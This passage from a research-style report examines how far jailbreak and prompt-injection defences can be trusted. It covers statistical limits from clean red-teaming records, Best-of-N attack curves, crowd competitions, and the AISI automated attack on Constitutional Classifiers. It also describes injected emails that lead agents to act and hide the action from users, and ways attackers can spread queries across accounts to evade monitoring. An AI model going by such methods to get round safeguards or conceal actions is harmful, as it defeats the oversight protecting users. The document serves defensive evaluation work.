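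They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. The theorems show only that no filtering method of these kinds works for every possible model. They admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof doesn't show that a deployed model would solve hidden puzzles and obey them. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as when a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016 through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The prompt-filter theorem also doesn't apply directly to safeguards that read the model's internal activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's final system.

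### Can a guarantee cover harm?

Critics of this approach object that the available guarantees cover properties nobody was very worried about. A developer who wants to know that a model will not help someone build a weapon instead gets a guarantee that the output of a particular filter will not change if someone edits a few characters.

The gap comes partly from how these proofs measure attacks, which is by how much they change the input. This is reasonable for images, because a slightly altered photo of a panda still shows a panda. In language, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. A larger limit on edits would include more harmless prompts along with the harmful ones and still miss many paraphrases.

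Harm itself is even harder to define. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends smoothing to models that write free text, adds a judge that sorts the answers into a fixed set of classes, such as harmful and harmless. The proof assumes the judge's error rate stays below a known limit. If the judge is itself a language model, the obvious way to establish that limit is to test it, but a test on ordinary answers would not show how often the judge is wrong about answers an attacker has chosen to mislead it. Erase-and-check has a similar gap, since its 92% figure describes one filter's performance on one list of blunt requests.

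The objection has much less force against security by design. A system can enforce a rule against sending private data to an unknown address by tracking where the data came from and where it is going, without needing a definition of harm. This approach works for prompt injection because the system can distinguish the user's words from a stranger's, but it doesn't work for jailbreaks, where the words come from the user and the danger depends on what the answer means. A developer could deny the model dangerous knowledge or tools, but legitimate users would lose them too.

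Supporters can also reply that a narrow guarantee is worth having because it still holds as attackers improve. If nobody can make an assistant send email while it reads a web page, a better-trained attacker can't either, and testers can focus on other risks. A stronger optimizer would have to attack something the guarantee doesn't cover, for instance by rephrasing the request or, with access to the weights, tampering with the model.

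An attacker could also look for a mistake in the program, like the one that let extra tokens past the output classifier in Anthropic's prototype. A proof about the classifier would not have covered that error, but people attacking the whole system found it.

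## How far a record of no successful attacks can be extrapolated

No proof covers a whole AI product, so developers still rely on records of failed attacks. People who hold the four positions disagree about what follows from such a record. Part of the disagreement is mathematical. Given some assumptions about the attacks, we can calculate how high the failure rate could be despite a clean record, and how likely a defence is to survive a longer attack. Most of the rest is about whether those assumptions hold for stronger attackers.

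### The rule of three

Suppose every attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A developer who sees *n* failures can't conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out values of *p* so high that a clean record would have been very unlikely. Statisticians usually take "very unlikely" to mean a probability below 5%, so the upper limit is the value of *p* for which

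(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3% after 100 attacks with no successes, and about 0.3% after 1,000. If the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of tests with the same number of attacks would have found a success.

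Published limits are sometimes higher because they come from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% at the upper end and changes the 3 to about 3.7. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a limit of this kind for hand-written prompt injections, which were tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they carried out tasks in a web browser. None of the 140 attacks succeeded, so the upper limit was 2.6%, where the rule of three would give 2.1%.

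A count of zero can depend on a decision about one or two cases. Saban left out 18 attempts, including two apparent successes, because the correct answer to a banking task had changed during the experiment. Including all 18 would have raised the limit to about 4.5%.

### Hours or participants

Anthropic's first bounty programme ended without a universal jailbreak on the prototype classifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't calculate an upper limit on the success rate, but the rule of three can be applied to their counts. With 183 active participants, the limit is 3/183, or about 1.6% per participant. With 3,000 hours, a cautious estimate of the total effort, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per hour. Counting the apparent universal jailbreak that depended on a programming error would raise the limit per participant to 2.6%.

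The two limits agree about the average participant, who on this count worked for 16 hours, since 16 times 0.1% is 1.6%. They differ for anyone who works much longer. If every hour is a separate trial with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that a specialist breaks the system in 1,000 hours could be as high as 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The limit per participant doesn't apply to the specialist, because it describes people who worked for about two days.

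Hours of work by one person are not really separate trials, any more than the messages in Kaur's example. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of hours, *m* is the number of hours per person, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two hours of work by the same person. *n_eff* is 3,000 if ρ is 0, and 183, the number of people, if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 hours count as about 345 independent hours, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. We can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every result is the same.

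Participants may not be independent either. People who have read the same published jailbreaks often start from the same ideas, a complaint Schneier made about cracking contests. If 183 participants pursued only 20 independent lines of attack between them, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 14% per line.

FAR.AI's July 2026 test has a clearer unit because a program assembled the attacks. None of the 1,500 attacks on each model, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit for each is 3/1,500, or 0.2% per attack. FAR.AI doesn't state this limit, which also assumes that the attacks are independent. All the attacks combined techniques from one list, so a safeguard that stops one technique may stop hundreds of attacks.

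### Surviving a longer attack

A developer may also want to know how much longer a defence that has survived so far will last. Suppose attackers break it at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance that it survives *t* hours is then e^(−λt). To average over the possible rates, we need a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the test. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats all rates as equally plausible.

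After *T* hours without a break, high rates have become much less plausible. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of λ is now T × e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over this distribution gives

∫ e^(−λt) × T e^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

If the further attack lasts *k* times as long as the test, so that t = kT, the chance of survival is 1/(1 + k). A defence that survived 3,000 hours has an even chance of surviving another 3,000. It has about a 9% chance of surviving another 30,000 hours, and about a 1% chance of surviving another 300,000.

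In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived this formula for computers that control aircraft, trains and power stations. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Under a uniform prior, a system must run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have an even chance of running another billion without failure. Engineers could divide the testing among many machines, but no realistic number would be enough.

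The answer depends on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini also give a general version, for priors that belong to the gamma family:

chance of survival = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

*b* acts like hours of testing without a successful attack, credited before the test begins. A smaller *a* makes very low rates more plausible, which favours the defence. The uniform prior corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The table shows the results for three values of *a*, with *b* set to 0.

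| Further effort | a = 1/2 | a = 1 (uniform) | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the test | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 times the test | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 100 times the test | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

The choice of prior matters little for an attack about as long as the test, but changes the answer a thousandfold for an attack a hundred times as long. Littlewood and Strigini show how optimistic someone would have to be to get a reassuring result. Suppose a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, and engineers want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million more. One prior that allows this conclusion already gave the system, before any testing, a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the 1,000 hours of testing added almost nothing.

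A gamma prior gives no probability to a defence being unbreakable, but we can add that possibility. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that nobody can break a certain defence, and that if it can be broken, the first break has an even chance of coming within 100 hours (a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 100). A breakable defence would survive 3,000 hours of testing only about 3% of the time, so surviving that long raises the probability that the defence is unbreakable from 10% to 78%. Its chance of surviving another 300,000 hours is also about 78%. If we had started with a 0.1% chance that it was unbreakable, its chance of surviving those further hours would be only 4%.

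People who disagree about whether a clean record is convincing may therefore be using the same mathematics with different starting beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which is a good reason to start with a low probability that a new safeguard is unbreakable.

The formula also assumes a constant break rate. The rate could fall if attackers use up their best ideas, or rise as they learn from failures and share what they find. It also changes when the developer changes the defence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that engineers can gain confidence in the repaired program only by running it for a long time without failure. On this view, a developer who replaces a classifier can't simply add the old one's testing hours to the new one's.

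Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In one dataset from a military-style command and control system, testers had found and fixed 40 faults after 6,380 units of running time, and the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th fault, they had run the system almost 12 times as long, but the expected time to the next failure was less than four times as long.

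### When the attacker changes

So far the future attackers have been like the testers. To see what happens if they aren't, suppose testers choose attacks at random from some distribution, and a fraction *p* of what they choose would break the defence. Another attacker chooses differently. For every input that breaks the defence, this attacker is at most *w* times as likely to try it as the testers were. Adding up over all the breaking inputs, the attacker's chance of success on one attempt is at most *w* times *p*. After *n* failed tests, the upper limit is therefore

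w × 3/n

For FAR.AI's test, the limit of 0.2% becomes 2% for an attacker with *w* = 10 and 20% for one with *w* = 100. When *w* reaches 500, the limit is 100%, and the test no longer rules out anything. If the testers would never have tried some breaking input, *w* is infinite and even a billion failed attacks give no limit.

FAR.AI's results on a weaker model suggest how large *w* can be. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the 500 expert-guided ones. Expert-guided attacks were thus about 26 times as likely to succeed, so *w* must be at least 26 for that model. If FAR.AI had run only the random attacks on Fable 5, and the same ratio applied, the limit for expert-guided attacks would have been 26 × 0.3%, or about 8%. FAR.AI also ran 500 expert-guided attacks, which lowered the limit to 0.6%, so testing the stronger attacker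 directly gave a much better limit than extrapolating from the weaker one, even with half as many attempts.

An attacker can also try more often. Suppose 300,000 independent failed attempts put the upper limit on the success rate at 1 in 100,000 per attempt. An attacker who makes a million attempts with the same methods could expect up to ten successes. The chance of at least one could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or 99.995%, so the test gives no useful limit on this attacker's chance of eventually getting through.

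However, most strong attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts aren't independent. If a system has two filters that each independently let through one random attempt in a thousand, a random attacker needs about a million attempts on average to pass both. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked an attempt may first find wording that passes one filter, then keep it and vary the rest until the attempt passes the other. This takes about 2,000 attempts if the two parts don't interfere with each other.

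A developer who made 30,000 random attempts on this system would probably see no successes and calculate an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the success rate per attempt. That limit would be correct for random attempts, but the attacker who works on one filter at a time would usually break the system within a few thousand. This is a simplified version of the attack by McKenzie and colleagues on layered safeguards. The rule of three can still apply to such attackers if the developer counts each complete search, with its full budget, as a single trial. The developer would then need about 300 independent searches to fail, with no successes, to lower the limit to 1%.

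### Forecasting from curves of effort

Developers can learn more when some attacks succeed, because they can measure how quickly the success rate rises with effort and extrapolate from that. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this with a simple attack. A program repeats a forbidden request with random changes, such as odd capitals and scrambled letters, until the model answers or the program has made *N* attempts.

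They used 159 harmful requests and had people check the answers that an automatic grader marked as successes. A single unaltered attempt got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer 0.6% of the requests. With altered versions, the program got answers to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The models are long out of date, but the shape of the curve is still of interest. For most of the models tested, the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests answered at least once, roughly followed

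−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The constants *a* and *b* differ from model to model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. With these values, the formula predicts a success rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and about 88% at 100,000, if the pattern continues that far.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000, or at 7,200 for images and sound. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

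Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why curves like this appear. Each request has its own chance of success per attempt. The easy ones fall early, so the requests that remain are harder and progress slows down. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unanswered shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The constant α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. A developer who has made *n* attempts on each request can then predict the result of *N* attempts:

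ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose attackers have succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the remaining 40% should shrink to 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 20%, so the success rate would be about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of attack, target model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, was off by 12 points on average, and its predictions were never too high. It assigns a success rate of zero to every request on which all 100 attempts failed, which is the same mistake as treating a clean red-teaming record as proof of robustness.

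They also found that the attack that works best with few attempts may not work best with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained program that adds text to the end of a request did better than random changes on the first attempt. Random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained program.

Other researchers have found cases that these formulas don't fit. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that one of the models in the Best-of-N data, a small version of Llama 3, doesn't follow the usual curve. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), an attack that combined several techniques succeeded on nearly every attempt for some requests, but rarely or never for many others. A single beta distribution can't describe both groups.

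*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. If so, a developer who fits a constant exponent to a short test will underestimate how often a long attack succeeds. Biroli proposes a model with five constants and uses data on 100 altered versions of each prompt to predict the results for 10,000. The tests covered only small open language models, mostly with an attack that adds noise to the numbers representing the prompt inside the language model. Biroli says the five-constant model doesn't describe attacks that improve step by step, which include most of the strongest ones.

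### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer with no successful attacks on record cannot extrapolate from a curve of successes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how close each attempt came to succeeding. A model that refuses a prompt may still have a small chance of answering it. A developer can estimate this chance by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call either one the prompt's elicitation probability.

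Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Draw a straight line through these points and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

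The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1% chance. The line then predicts about 10% for the top 1 in 10,000 and about 32% for the top 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answer, but extrapolating from it would predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts succeeds about a third of the time.

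Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, were too low 72% of the time.

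Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. An error of a factor of ten is large if a developer needs to know whether a failure will happen once or ten times, but the developer can still use the forecast to anticipate a failure that an ordinary test would miss.

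Developers who run bounty programmes could record similar information. Sharma and colleagues published how many questions each report had answered. The classifiers' scores on blocked attempts would be more informative, since an attempt that barely crosses the blocking threshold almost got through. Nobody has shown that such scores predict universal jailbreaks, but a developer could check this on an older system that people later broke.

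### Where extrapolation stops working

In the forecasts that succeeded, the later attacks came from the same process as the earlier ones, the target and grader stayed the same, and the scale usually increased between tenfold and a thousandfold. Feng and colleagues warn that their constants describe one attacker, one target, one grader and one set of requests, and may change if any of these does. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and note that real attackers may adapt.

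Even a small change in method can make a forecast of attack success far too low. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with an existing jailbreak that fills the prompt with many examples of a model obeying harmful requests. Random changes alone took about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the combination took 274. A curve fitted to the original attack would have predicted its later results fairly well but overestimated how many attempts someone using both techniques would need.

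Extrapolation failed more badly in Saban's experiment. After finding no successes in 140 attacks on the browser agents, Saban tested the same two models as coding agents, placing hand-written attacks in some of the instruction files, called skills, that these agents load. The most successful method worked in 40 of 40 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The limit of 2.6% was a reasonable estimate for the earlier attacks on browser agents, but it would have been badly wrong for the models in general.

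Saban also ran a simple automated attacker against the browser agents. Its 100 attempts also failed, but they were five tries at each of 20 combinations of model, task and starting text. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is 3% if every attempt counts separately and about 14% if each combination counts once. Saban spent only about $10 on the test and says the result doesn't put an upper limit on what a fully trained attacker could achieve.

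We can try to extrapolate over kinds of attack instead of individual attempts. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced good software *n* times out of *n*. If every success rate seemed equally plausible at first, a standard formula gives the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Sharma and colleagues list about eight kinds of technique that participants used on the prototype, including role play, encoded text, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. None produced a universal jailbreak. If we treat these as eight independent trials, the formula gives a 1 in 10 chance that a ninth kind would work, and a 10/19 chance, or about 53%, that at least one of the next ten would.

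This estimate is very rough, because new kinds of attack don't arrive at random. People invent them after learning which old ones failed, and a stronger optimizer may invent them faster. Both are reasons to think the real chance of a break is higher than estimated.

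## Whether people are still the strongest attackers

A system's record of surviving human attacks is most informative if people are the best attackers available. If some program or model is much better, the record leaves out the attackers a developer should worry about most.

Whether people are the strongest attackers has long depended on the task. Nasr and colleagues point out that in ordinary computer security, people think of most new attacks and use programs as tools, except when the attack is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Fooling image classifiers was also a simple search, and programs that used little compute did it far more reliably than any person could. Researchers then tried similar programs on language models, but the programs were slow and used a lot of compute, and skilled people regularly outdid them.

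### Conversations against single messages

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested experienced red-teamers and six automated attacks against four defences that retrain a small Llama 3 model to resist jailbreaks. Both sides tried to get answers to the same 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The table shows the share of requests that each side got the model to answer.

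| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 52% | 5% | 8% |
| LAT | 75% | 6% | 10% |
| DERTA | 88% | 35% | 68% |
| CYGNET | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result.

The people could hold a conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues knew of one automated attack that works through conversation, but they left it out because its code wasn't public. But two of the programs could use the model's weights, which the people never saw. The experiment shows that programs limited to one message missed many weaknesses, but not whether people would also beat a program that could hold a conversation. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing people with the programs.

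More recent tests suggest that much of human attackers' advantage came from using several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a study of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded a few percent of the time, while multi-message attacks succeeded nearly 25% of the time. The rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few percent to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models. The headline attributes these attacks to AI, so programs can apparently use multi-message attacks too. However, Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-message attacks better than single-message ones.

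### People and search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in 2025. They took 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both their human competitors and their search program had attempted, against the same defences and target models. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

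The human figure pools everyone who tried. More than 500 people entered the competition, though usually fewer than 500 attempted any one scenario. The program had a single run at each. Pooling makes a large difference. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of beating a defence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Some human successes were rare. When GPT-5 Mini was protected by Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, only two or three submissions in a thousand succeeded.

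More runs would probably also have helped the program. If every run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of two independent runs would succeed in about 90% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, because a run is more likely to fail in a scenario where an earlier run failed. Nasr and colleagues noticed that the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so starting again might have helped more than continuing.

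Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. People put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the prizes rewarded short prompts, so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. With so few people and scenarios, the results suggest only that one run of the program was roughly as good as one very committed person, although a crowd was clearly better than either.

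OpenAI's GPT-Red has since reversed the result on another set of scenarios, scoring 84% to people's 13%, though on unequal terms. GPT-Red was specially trained as an attacker, unlike the model behind Nasr and colleagues' search program.

Such training may matter because it finds wording that people wouldn't write. Saban argues that this explains why published automated attacks on browser agents have reported success rates of 42% to 98%. To test the idea, Saban rewrote several of those attacks by hand from their descriptions, and none of 40 attempts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. However, the published rates mostly came from older models, and the rewritten attacks may have failed because models had improved. Saban cites Anthropic measurements in which the success rate of one kind of browser attack fell from 49.36% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on its successor. Saban's low-budget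 automated search also failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rewritten attacks failed because of their wording or because the models were newer.

### What crowds achieve

Two large public competitions show what people can do with prompt injection when many of them try. The security company Gray Swan AI ran both on its website with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute.

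*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, which lasted about a month in spring 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, about 3.4% of the time. All 22 models failed repeatedly, and participants eventually triggered every forbidden behaviour on the list. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed into the chat.

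*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder goal. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants knew the conversation so far and exactly which action they had to cause, more than most criminals would know. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

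These low rates partly reflect inexperienced participants and rough first drafts. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Even so, about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 320 per scenario, produced a success in only 13 of 37 scenarios. By the rule of three, a scenario with 320 independent failures and no successes could still have a success rate of nearly 1% per attempt.

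A few people strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes of wording, and found five groups of them. A different person wrote all the attacks in each of the four leading groups. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. To learn whether people can still beat programs, a developer therefore needs results from attackers as good as these four, rather than the average participant's success rate.

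### An automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against a deployed version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence with a long record of resisting human attackers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack also worked against the classifier that checks messages to OpenAI's GPT-5. Its only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each message.

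Finding the jailbreak for Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The jailbreak raised the average score on harmful questions, including questions not used to develop it, from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when combined with basic prompting strategies. Participants in one of Anthropic's later bounty programmes sent 695,000 queries and found four universal jailbreaks. The versions of the system may have differed, and the participants' total includes queries from everyone who failed, but the automated attack's advantage seems to have come from cheap queries rather than from needing fewer of them.

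The $330 does not cover most of the work. The Institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The attack also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, the Institute used a simple jailbreak that people had found, though it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. The Institute also says that the less skilled attackers whom the classifiers are meant to stop would struggle to use the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added protections against this attack.

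The attack shows that the classifiers' long record of withstanding people gave no assurance that they would withstand a well-funded specialist with a program, who could then sell the result. It doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could have broken them for $330.

### Limiting what an attacker can learn

The Institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. This matters because an optimizer needs feedback, and a developer can restrict how much it gets. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper on the attack, the search triggers a relatively large number of flags. The Institute says these flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned.

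If the classifier blocks half of 660,000 queries and the developer closes an account after 100 blocked messages, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's most recent published system, an ordinary user would reach the limit after about 200,000 messages, though a biologist asking about viruses could reach it much sooner.

The same rule hinders human attackers less than programs. The people who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later programme reported about 27 hours' work on average, which is about 1,600 messages at one a minute. If the classifier blocked half of them, each person would need eight accounts. Monitoring for repeated blocked messages therefore removes much of the advantage that programs have, so surviving skilled human attack is better evidence for a service that does this than for one that lets anyone keep trying.

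An attacker could still spread the queries over many accounts. The Institute recommends "batch-level" monitoring, in which the developer looks for suspicious patterns across many messages instead of judging each one alone. The developer would then have to recognise that the accounts belong together, and nobody has published evidence of how reliably developers can do this when an attacker tries to hide the connection.

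A more serious objection is that attackers could develop an attack on a model with public weights, where nobody is counting their failures, and send only the finished version to the real target. McKenzie and colleagues attacked layered safeguards this way and succeeded on 33% of requests, although they had first tested the target's separate components.

How well attacks transfer depends on which model the attacker practises on. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a model with public weights, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and those that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it 1% to 5% of the time. Attacks in the first competition followed the same general pattern, and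 models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

Practising on a weak public model thus does little to help an attacker against the most robust systems, but a patient attacker can succeed even with a low transfer rate. If each prepared attack has an independent 2% chance of working, 100 attacks have an 87% chance of at least one success, and 100 messages might attract little attention. These figures come from prompt injections, and attacks on classifiers could transfer better or worse.

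### Models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks

The Institute's success doesn't mean that programs can now cheaply break every safeguard. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to break four leading models with combinations of known jailbreak techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how many combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one of five dangerous subjects, and gives an estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

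| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 chosen by an expert | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

A single experienced red-teamer chose all 500 expert attacks, using the same 67 techniques as the random search. On Grok 4.5, these attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal jailbreaks as those from the random search, and the gap was even wider on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer knew from experience which techniques work well together and left out those that seldom help. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to a particular model, and doing so could have produced even more universal jailbreaks.

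This is strong evidence that human judgement improves on chance, but random assembly is about the weakest kind of automated attacker. Timm and colleagues also found that the expert's attacks did best on the same models and subjects as the random ones. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones. A program that learned which techniques worked could perhaps have matched the expert.

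For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks FAR.AI left out matter more. It excluded every attack that adapts to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI also uses the word "floor" for its Minimal Standard, a list of publicly known attacks that every leading model should withstand.

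The grading also favoured the models. When Timm and colleagues checked 600 answers by hand, their automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If such errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of answer, which makes the effect hard to estimate. Some attacks that FAR.AI recorded as partial successes may have been universal.

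A separate study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), did include adaptive attacks, which improve over repeated attempts. It used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes, while disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. This suggests that FAR.AI tested Fable 5 mainly with the kind of attack it resists best.

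### Claims to have broken the same models

People have also claimed to have broken these models, but their claims are hard to check. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he said were its answers on subjects such as explosives and hacking. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers came from another model and the rest contained only public information. It added that he had got past the model's conversational refusals, which are separate from the classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. No independent body has confirmed either account. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the reported jailbreaks were minor.

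Outsiders have few ways to settle such disputes. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, complains that confidentiality agreements keep researchers from publishing their findings, and that companies judge the severity of reports in private while having a reason to play them down. Researchers may also break a company's rules just by looking for harmful answers. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has experience of the problem and an interest in changing it. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks might help. According to Kumari's *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, has published a first framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

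The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol is better because it comes from a government body. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse before the model launched. FAR.AI later tried 1,500 fixed attacks for cyber misuse and found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses in between, and the two organisations used different requests and standards. Still, the simplest explanation is that the experts succeeded because they could study the model's replies and adapt, which a fixed list of attacks doesn't allow.

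### Advantages by type of task

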